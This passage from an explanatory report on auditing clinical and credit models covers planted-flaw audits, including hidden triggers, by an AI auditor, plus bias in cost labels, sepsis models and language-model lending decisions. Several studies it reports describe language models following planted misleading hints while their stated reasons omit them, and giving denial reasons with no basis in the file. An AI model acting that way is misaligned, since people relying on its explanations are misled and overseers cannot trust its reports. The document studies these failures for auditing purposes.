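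Opus named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It did so for all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted limit, but for only one of the three with a hidden trigger. When the researchers withheld the weights, it guessed the jawbone rule every time and got the direction of the fault wrong, so it must have learned something from the weights. But simple statistics could find the same 15 flaws. For example, a network that ignores a rule usually has small weights on that rule's inputs, which a few lines of code can detect. The researchers chose these statistics knowing which kinds of flaw to look for.

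Opus was much worse at recognising healthy networks, which a hospital needs an auditor to do when deciding whether to install a model. It cleared two of the five without prompting, and a third only when the researchers demanded an answer, which it called tentative. It wrongly reported a flaw in the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Technical interruptions affected several of these audits, so Opus may be better at this than the results suggest.

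The study also shows how a planted-flaw test can miss the auditor's failures. Four early networks had a second, unintended fault. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Opus found the planted flaw in all four networks but did not report the second fault in any of them. If the researchers had counted only the planted flaws, Opus would have had a perfect score on those networks.

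Testing the networks' decisions against the protocol worked better than reading the weights. It found every flawed network and took 0.4 seconds for the whole set. The test was possible because the four rules give a correct answer for any request, but a lender has no such rules for who will repay.

### How far the results carry

In all three studies, the auditor knew roughly what to look for. The stroke prompt listed the three kinds of problem, the simulation prompt included an instruction to find groups with distorted risks, and the radiotherapy prompt included the protocol. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, saliency maps gave no usable warning of an unsuspected shortcut, and language models may have the same weakness. The stroke study gives no detection rate for kinds of flaw not listed in the prompt.

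The planted effects were also large. Nearly all the subgroups and steps that Astra had to find shifted the log-odds by 1.0 or more. A shift of 0.3 would raise a 20% risk to about 25%, which could change a lending decision for someone near the cut-off. Astra missed the one reversal of about that size, and nobody tested subgroups or steps with effects that small.

Rare flaws are even harder to find. If a fifth of radiotherapy requests have a missing structure and target volumes are spread evenly, about one request in 400 falls inside the hidden trigger. A random sample of 150 requests would then have only a 31% chance of including any that do. In the black-box test, Opus could choose its own 150 requests and found the trigger in only one of three networks.

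Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 to 25 named inputs. A model with 21 inputs has 210 pairs of inputs, while the complex credit models that Blattner and Spiess tested had 652 inputs and about 212,000 pairs. An auditor with enough queries can still search that many pairs, but there are about 46 million combinations of three. Even a small colour photograph has more than 11 billion pairs of pixel values. The largest network in these studies had 38,401 weights, and a hospital's image classifier may be far larger.

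Hospitals and lenders can run tests like these themselves without waiting for larger studies. Liu and Yang added their flaws to the models' outputs, which requires neither retraining nor access to the weights. A lender could do the same to a vendor's credit model by putting a small program between the model and the auditor that lowers the score for a chosen group. If it planted shifts of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in different copies and left others untouched, the lender could learn which flaws its auditor is likely to miss in that model and how often the auditor raises a false alarm.

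## What outcome records reveal that queries cannot

An auditor can query a model thousands of times without learning whether its outputs are right. In Liu and Yang's simulation, for example, many women farmers' deaths were missing from the training labels, and queries alone would not have revealed the resulting errors. To find such errors, an auditor has to compare past predictions with records of what later happened to the people they were about.

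In several well-documented medical cases, the models computed roughly what their developers had trained them to compute. The faults came from how the training records were created, so even a perfect description of the model would not have revealed them.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems use a commercial risk score to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra help from nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a widely used score at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

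The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the model's inputs, which were the previous year's insurance claims and did not include race. They also had the model's scores and knew its label, each patient's total medical spending in the following year. They linked these data to health records containing diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure.

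They then compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, a score that means the same thing for both groups satisfies:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

At the 97th percentile of the model's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses partly reflects how often people see a doctor, so the researchers also checked test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

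The gap almost disappeared when the researchers compared spending instead of health. At the median score, spending in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so the model predicted spending about equally well for both groups. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. A model that predicts spending accurately therefore gives Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients.

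Queries could not have revealed this, because they return only a predicted cost, not how sick anyone is. Even a perfectly faithful attribution would only have listed the claims behind each score. An auditor with outcome records would still have passed the model if those records covered only payments, since the model was trained to predict them. The auditor might have learned from the developer's documentation that the label was cost, which is a good reason for suspicion, but would still have needed health records to measure the effect.

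The study's best-known figure is that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no model could know in advance, so the figure describes the size of the problem better than what a new model would achieve.

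To get a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three models that differed only in their labels. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
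| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Because the inputs and the training method stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity. The manufacturer found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to test a label combining health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

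Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same number of people from each score level but picked them at random.

### Inputs that reflect what clinicians already suspect

Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model used a form of logistic regression to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. In an independent test at the University of Michigan, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that its AUROC there was 0.63. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about one in eight of which involved sepsis. The alerts did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

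According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would and had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. Epic also said the model might have helped the 183 patients, which is a fair point. But the threshold can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases.

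Epic had reported much better accuracy, partly because it used a different label for sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't show precisely when the illness began.

The Michigan test also did not show how much of the model's limited accuracy came from doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics hours before the patient meets the formal criteria, and the model used antibiotics as an input. An auditor could learn by querying the model that an antibiotic order raises the score, but would need to know when the doctor placed the order to determine whether the alert gave the doctor any new information.

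*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers recalculated the model's accuracy using each patient's highest score up to a given time. They also built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without data on clinicians' orders.

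| Scores included | Epic model's AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Comparison model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | not reported |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
| Before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Before clinicians acted, the Epic model was no better than chance. Some of its fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is to be expected, because predictions made earlier in a stay have less information to draw on. The comparison model, which never had clues from doctors' behaviour, fell by 0.09. This suggests that losing those clues accounts for very roughly 0.06 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15. Whatever the exact share, the model wasn't identifying patients whom clinicians had yet to notice.

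Epic replied that hospitals using the model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, also found that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. These results are compatible with Kamran and colleagues' findings. An alert can prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion one of its members already has, so measuring a score's accuracy doesn't show whether displaying it helps patients.

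### Audits of the revised sepsis model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the new version adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

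*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent audit of the new version. It covers 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, starting when each system switched to the new model. Staff saw alerts only from the new model, but the old one ran in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. They excluded scores from after sepsis onset, then repeated the analysis using only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

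| Health system | Threshold needed | AUROC before sepsis onset | AUROC before clinicians acted | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site, and its accuracy barely fell when the researchers excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of the original problem. The thresholds varied widely, however, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff far too many alerts. The results also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count by then, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage.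 These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

An audit can also be distorted if staff act on the model's alerts while it is under way. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts a patient as infected only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help create the label that makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

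Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided feedback from alerts by running the new model silently at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). Across 31,951 hospitalisations, the model had an AUROC of 0.86, well within the range that Wong and colleagues found, so this feedback probably doesn't explain much of its apparent accuracy.

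That figure uses one score per patient, the highest. Clinicians see alerts throughout a stay, so Tuttle and colleagues also checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. On this measure, the AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six when counted per patient. Wong and colleagues found that the AUROC fell less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window, perhaps because their hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients. An audit report that gives only the per-patient figure can make the model look much more useful than it is on the ward.

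Patients may meet the definition of sepsis too late for it to guide treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Wong and colleagues' audit, the median warning before onset ranged from about two to ten hours, depending on the site. Eight cases are too few for a firm comparison, but a model can warn before the labeled onset and still be later than when clinicians would have started antibiotics.

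### Treatment that makes a dangerous condition look safe

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, but that a simpler system trained on the same data produced the misleading rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. The rule matched the data because hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

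A model that used this pattern to send people with asthma home would have withheld the care that was keeping them alive. The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they worried about similar patterns nobody had noticed, so they chose logistic regression instead.

Ordinary outcome records would not have exposed the danger. In one of the project's datasets, 11% of patients died. Suppose, using invented figures, that 8% of patients with asthma die in intensive care and that 20% would die at home. If hospitals send all of them to intensive care, the records contain only the 8% death rate. Every accuracy test based on those records will then pass a model that predicts 8% and fail one that predicts 20%. An auditor needs treatment records to see that the 8% rate depends on intensive care, and even those can't be used to estimate the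 20% rate if nobody with asthma went home.

Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model from 14,199 of these patients' records. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly above logistic regression's 0.843. The model showed the asthma effect and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with no result for a common kidney test, probably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well.

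The model didn't show the reason for any of these effects. None of its 46 inputs recorded treatment, so the explanation for the asthma effect came from knowledge of how hospitals treated asthma patients. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues could only suspect that treatment was the reason there too. An auditor could now find the direction of each effect in a neural network by changing one input at a time, so opacity is a weaker objection than it was in the 1990s. Someone would still have to recognise which effects were dangerous and find out how hospitals had treated the patients.

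The model also could not show what the risk for asthma should be. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a physician edited the model to give patients with asthma an average risk. The paper calls this a conservative choice, since the true risk without extra care may be higher. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) explains that adding treatment as an input may not solve the problem either, because asthma affects survival partly through treatment. Any repair is also likely to make the model look less accurate on past patients, who all received the old treatment.

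Whether the asthma effect is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model good for health insurers but not for deciding on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the usual care, whereas a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how that patient would fare without that care.

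### Borrowers whose repayment nobody observes

Lenders observe repayment only on the loans they make, so an auditor can't directly check whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Missing outcomes can far outnumber recorded ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembles 390,644 applications to LendingClub from 2012. The company issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277 applications. If LendingClub had approved every application, the default rate could have been anywhere from about 2%, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to about 89%, if none had. The repayment records alone can't narrow this range.

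Lenders try to narrow the gap in their outcome records with reject inference, which uses the behaviour of approved applicants to estimate how refused ones would have repaid. A simple version weights each approved borrower to also represent similar people who were refused. Suppose 100 applicants have nearly identical records, and the lender approves 20 of them, of whom two default. Each approved borrower represents five applicants, so the estimate is ten defaults among the 100.

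The estimate depends on two assumptions:

- Among applicants with the same recorded information, approval has nothing to do with how likely they are to repay. If a loan officer picked the 20 after seeing bank statements that are missing from the data, the other 80 are probably worse risks than the estimate implies.
- Every kind of applicant has some chance of approval. In the LendingClub data, 46% of applications had a credit score below 660, and the company issued no loans to any of them, so there is nobody to stand in for these applicants.

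An auditor can't check the first assumption with data on approved borrowers alone. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) reports that Crook and Banasik tested reject inference in 2004 and found that it works only under narrow conditions.

Statisticians can relax the first assumption if they have a "shadow variable", which predicts repayment but had no separate influence on approval. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and found no usable shadow variable there or in a second, much larger application. The same problem applies to lending generally, because a lender tries to use everything that predicts repayment. Any characteristic in its files that would make a good shadow variable has therefore probably already affected its decisions. An auditor is more likely to find one in information that the lender did not have or could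 not use.

A model can agree with past refusals even when both are wrong. *AI-BAAM* (2025) built a credit scorecard for small businesses in Malaysia from data on approved applicants, then applied it to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 97% of them as high risk and none as low risk, and the paper concludes that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. But nobody knew whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the result shows only that the scorecard agreed with the earlier decisions.

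A lender can get direct evidence about the applicants it would normally refuse by approving a random sample of them. If about 25% of 1,000 such loans defaulted, the estimated default rate would be accurate to within about three percentage points, at 95% confidence. The lender would have to accept the losses, and some borrowers would be left with debts they couldn't repay. The lender would therefore probably limit the experiment to people just below the cut-off, so an auditor would still have no outcomes for those far below it.

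## Language models in clinical and credit decisions

The sepsis and credit models in the earlier sections take a fixed list of inputs and return a number. A language model takes text, such as a doctor's note or a written loan application, and produces more text. To do so, it repeatedly calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers are testing these models on credit, hiring and triage decisions, although US bank supervisors' guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

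When a language model's input is free text, an auditor has no fixed list of inputs to alter one at a time. A late payment may appear as "missed March", "30 days past due" or an apology from the applicant, and each phrasing may affect the output differently. The institution's instructions to the model are also part of the input, so an audit covers one model with one set of instructions. If a lender changes the instructions from rating applications to ranking them, it needs a new audit.

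A language model can also state reasons for its answer. It generates these reasons in the same way as any other text, and they may not match the computation that produced the answer, even when they look like the explanation an auditor wants.

### How the question affects the verdict

Many auditors send a model applications that are identical except for a name that suggests the applicant's race or sex. Some have found that models favour minority applicants, while others have found that models penalise them. The format of the question might explain the disagreement. In a benchmark on charitable aid, the same models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some minority claimants when ranking appeals side by side.

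In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote 12 fictional cases for each task under 40 different names. Five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated single cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked cases in sets of four.

The researchers did not find the reversal. They planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in each task and format, and none showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance alone. In lending, for example, the models rated applications with Black names 0.045 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.074), which would have been statistically significant if it had been the only comparison.

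An applicant's position in the list had a larger estimated effect on rank than race or sex. Applicants at the top of a list of four gained an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The confidence interval for the gap between these two figures includes zero, so position may not matter more than demographics. A hospital or lender can reduce the position effect by having the model rank the list in several shuffled orders and averaging the ranks.

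The models ranked four applications equally every time they differed only in the name. This is not evidence of fairness, because the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When the researchers asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of the sets that differed only in the name as tests of fairness or bias. The informative rankings therefore came from sets that varied both the names and the quality of the applications, with each race appearing equally often at each level of quality. The models described only 2% of these sets as fairness tests when answering in their own words, but 70% when choosing from a multiple-choice list. They also chose that answer for 74% of control sets with no racial contrast, so the list itself probably prompted it.

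The researchers also found a false disparity in one of their extra tests. Under one new wording of the rating instructions, applications with Black names appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations below those with White names. But the schedule had happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, versus 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01.

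The size of the effect these results can rule out depends on the task. In hiring, 3,000 further rankings let Vohra and Ravikiran rule out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places, or about one place in every 19 rankings. They could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage. When they planted known differences in the triage rankings, they recovered those of a quarter of a place or more but couldn't distinguish a tenth of a place from zero. A triage model that moved patients with Black names down one place in every five rankings could therefore have gone undetected.

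The models could also return ties, so the reversal might still appear when an auditor requires a strict ranking. Names were the only signal of race, so the results don't cover dialect, photographs or explicit statements of the applicant's race.

### Mortgage audits that found differences

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) found much larger differences in an earlier audit, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They varied only the applicant's race and credit score in 1,000 real US mortgage applications, then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further tests, they replaced the stated race with a name, or with the city in the applicant's state that had the highest or lowest share of Black residents.

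| Signal of race | Approval gap against Black applicants | Extra interest |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 percentage points | 0.35 percentage points |
| Name | 1.3 percentage points | 0.10 percentage points |
| City | Not significant | 0.06 percentage points |

In a study by Bowen and colleagues, stating that an applicant was Black reduced the chance of approval about as much as lowering a White applicant's credit score by 120 points. All eight models tested, which were available in April 2024, suggested higher interest rates for applicants described as Black. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf language model for underwriting, but a chatbot that advises customers could still receive their names and addresses.

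Much of the contrast with Vohra and Ravikiran's results comes from the signal, since the approval gap falls from 8.5 points to 1.3 when only the name differs. Sample size is a less likely explanation, at least for yes-or-no hiring decisions, because Vohra and Ravikiran could detect a gap of about half a percentage point there. But they didn't ask for interest rates, where Bowen and colleagues found the most consistent differences. They also used newer models and far fewer cases. Running Bowen and colleagues' mortgage applications through current models would help show whether the results differ because the models have changed or because the two audits used different questions.

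An auditor also needs to count how often a model gives no usable answer. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for 74% of applications that described the applicant as Black and for nearly all that described the applicant as White. A lender that looked only at the usable answers would miss this difference in treatment.

Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced its interest-rate gap by about 60%. Later evidence suggests that such instructions are unreliable. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 mortgage applications that real lenders had refused. Each model received each application twice, once with the income level and minority share of its actual neighbourhood, and once with those of a mostly White neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan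 area.

Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The largest gap was for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original versions and 34.0% of the altered ones. Telling this model to ignore neighbourhood demographics reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

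These figures probably overstate the risk for a real lender. The prompt stated the minority share outright, and it left out credit scores, which gave the models less financial information. The researchers also tested three of the models in a chat format different from the one used to train them, which may have weakened the effect of the instructions. Still, a lender that relies on an anti-bias instruction should test that exact instruction on its own model.

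### Which words in a clinical note mattered

Auditors can apply attribution methods to text by treating each token as an input. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used this approach to look for words that revealed the outcome the model was meant to predict. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a small language model, to predict next-day discharge from clinical notes. They studied 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery, 438 of which ended the next day.

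Notes from the day of surgery may contain the surgeon's plan, such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". Such phrases reflect what staff already think, as did the antibiotic orders in Epic's first sepsis model. The researchers filtered the notes by date, but this doesn't remove plans written in advance.

The researchers estimated SHAP values for the tokens in the training notes. They then masked tokens that had high attributions and appeared on a list of suspect terms, such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". They trained a new copy of the model on the masked notes and tested this model and the original on unmasked notes.

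| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Next-day discharges identified | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (average squared error of the predicted probability; lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model identified fewer discharges, but its probabilities were more accurate. Attribution shifted from explicit discharge terms towards descriptions of the patient's condition and progress. Cho and colleagues conclude that masking weakened the model's reliance on the suspect words.

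The model may have partly shifted to other words with the same meaning. In the researchers' example, masking "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" leaves "Likely home", which still reveals the plan. SHAP values can't show whether the descriptions that gained attribution are signs of recovery or further clues to what the surgeon intended. The method also searched only for listed suspect terms, so it would have missed, for example, a ward's standard phrase for patients about to leave if the list didn't include its words.

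The retrained model could have learned to associate masks with patients soon going home, because masks appeared only where a training note had contained a suspect term. If so, it would predict fewer discharges from test notes, which had no masks. It did identify fewer discharges, but losing the original clues could also have caused this. Cho and colleagues didn't train a comparison model with random words masked, so it is unclear how much of the change came from masking these particular words.

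An auditor could test for remaining dependence by adding "likely home tomorrow" to the test notes and measuring how much each model's prediction changes. The auditor would then repeat the test with paraphrases, such as "family will collect her in the morning". If the first phrase matters less after retraining but the paraphrases matter more, the dependence has shifted to the paraphrases.

The hospital might not need the notes, because a collection of decision trees that used only coded records, such as procedures and demographics, reached an AUROC of 0.95.

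### Testing an internal component

Changing words shows how the whole network responds. An auditor with white-box access can also use activation patching to test whether a particular internal component affects a decision. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, illustrate the method with an imaginary model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. The test has five steps:

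1. Choose a "clean" description that the model labels urgent, such as one that mentions chest pressure and pain spreading down the arm.
2. Write a "corrupted" version that replaces those symptoms with less worrying ones but still reads naturally. Check that the model is now less likely to label it urgent.
3. Run the model on the clean description and save the activations, which are the numbers that each internal component produces.
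4. Run the model on the corrupted description, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the output moves back towards "urgent", then repeat the test for other components.

If F is the chosen measure of the output, the effect of component k is:

effect of k = F(corrupted description with k patched) − F(corrupted description)

A large effect is evidence that the component carries information the model uses to distinguish the two descriptions. In the imaginary study, the researchers measure success by the probability of "urgent" and identify several components that seem important. The auditors repeat the calculation using the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent", which are the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. On this measure, some of those components have almost no effect or a negative one.

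For example, suppose the model can also answer "unclear", and patching a component changes only the logit for that answer, from 3 to 0.

| Answer | Logit before patching | Probability before | Logit after patching | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 9% | 1 | 24% |
| Non-urgent | 2 | 24% | 2 | 67% |
| Unclear | 3 | 67% | 0 | 9% |

The probability of "urgent" nearly triples, but "non-urgent" still leads by exactly the same margin. The component affects how likely the model is to give one of these two answers, but not which of them is more likely.

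Lan and colleagues' auditors reject the study's central claim because it relied on probability. They are right to reject it if the hospital wants to know how the model chooses between "urgent" and "non-urgent". But if the hospital sends an alert whenever the probability of "urgent" exceeds 20%, probability would be the relevant measure, and this component would trigger an alert. The auditor needs to know how the hospital uses the output before choosing the output measure F.

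A large patching effect also doesn't show that the model depends on the component, because other components may carry the same information. To test this, the auditor can disable the component during the clean run and check whether the model still outputs "urgent". Even then, another part of the network may compensate. The result also depends on the corrupted description used, so the auditor should repeat the test with several versions. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same behaviour arises in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results incomparable.

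### Do stated reasons mention what changed the answer?

An auditor can test a model's stated reasons by changing one fact, finding cases where the answer changes, and checking whether the reasons mention that fact. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this process for decisions on loans, hiring and university admissions. A language model suggested factors that might matter, and for each factor the researchers generated pairs of applications that differed in it. They reported a factor as an unmentioned influence if it significantly changed decisions but the audited model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

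In the loan test, which used 2,500 synthetic applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair with the same debt-to-income ratio, the reasoning described the ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. The ratio may have influenced both decisions, but it can't explain why they differed.

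Some of the other decisions may have flipped by chance, in which case the models had no influence of religion to mention. The method also discards factors that models cite, so it can find omissions but can't measure how complete a model's stated reasons usually are.

Agarwal and colleagues found that language models gave reasons for denying mortgages that had no basis in the application. They prompted the models to choose from the nine standard denial reasons that US mortgage lenders report, but included no information about credit history. Llama-Open-Finance-8B still gave credit history as a reason. Among applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia that it refused both in their original form and with a White neighbourhood substituted, it gave this reason for 53% of the originals and 46% of the altered versions. A lender that copied it into an adverse action notice would give the applicant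 a reason that nothing in the file supported.

Mistral-7B refused applications at nearly the same rate whether they listed the original neighbourhood or a White one, so a comparison of approval rates would have shown almost no disparity. But for applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51% of refusals with the original neighbourhood and 8% with the White one. Applicants can't correct or dispute "other", and US rules require specific reasons for a refusal.

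Tests using medical questions have found similar omissions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 medical exam questions and added a hint that a wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of its explanations but chose the hinted option about as often as the other two models, which almost never acknowledged it.

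The researchers also hid the part of the question that each step of a model's reasoning had quoted. This changed the answer only about 10% of the time. The result is weaker evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful, because a question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and the model may have used all of them.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited medical questions by changing details such as a patient's age or the severity of a condition. In an average of 73% of cases across 11 mostly small or older models, the answer stayed the same and the written reasoning did not mention the edit. Xu and colleagues treat this as a sign that the reasoning doesn't track the evidence, but two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Reasoning that leaves out an irrelevant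 change of age may still be faithful. One of the paper's examples is a clearer failure, because the question asked about chronic mountain sickness and Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning discussed the acute form.

Some models write a long reasoning trace before the answer that users see. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared what the trace and the answer reveal. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either asserted that a wrong option was correct or gave invented clinical evidence for it. For a subset of 1,153 questions, they checked whether the visible answer mentioned the added sentence.

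| Model | Chose the option after a bare assertion | Mentioned the assertion | Chose the option after invented evidence | Mentioned the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 73% | 27% | 63% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 7% | 43% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 13% | 21% | 48% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the invented evidence but mentioned it less often. The reasoning traces were much more informative. In the two models with readable traces, at least 81% of the traces mentioned the misleading sentence.

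When the visible answer didn't mention the misleading text, the model had followed that text in 61% to 88% of cases if it was a bare assertion, but in only 2% to 15% if it was invented evidence. A doctor who sees no mention of outside influence therefore can't tell whether misleading text affected the answer without knowing which kind the model received.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also used another language model to detect steered answers, without showing it the misleading sentence. With guidance on what to look for, it caught 78% of the steered answers from gpt-oss-120b's traces, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. From visible answers alone, it caught at most 32% for any model. The researchers developed the guidance on the same data, so the detector may perform worse on new cases. Even with 78% detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, only about one alarm in seven would be correct if one answer in 100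 were steered.

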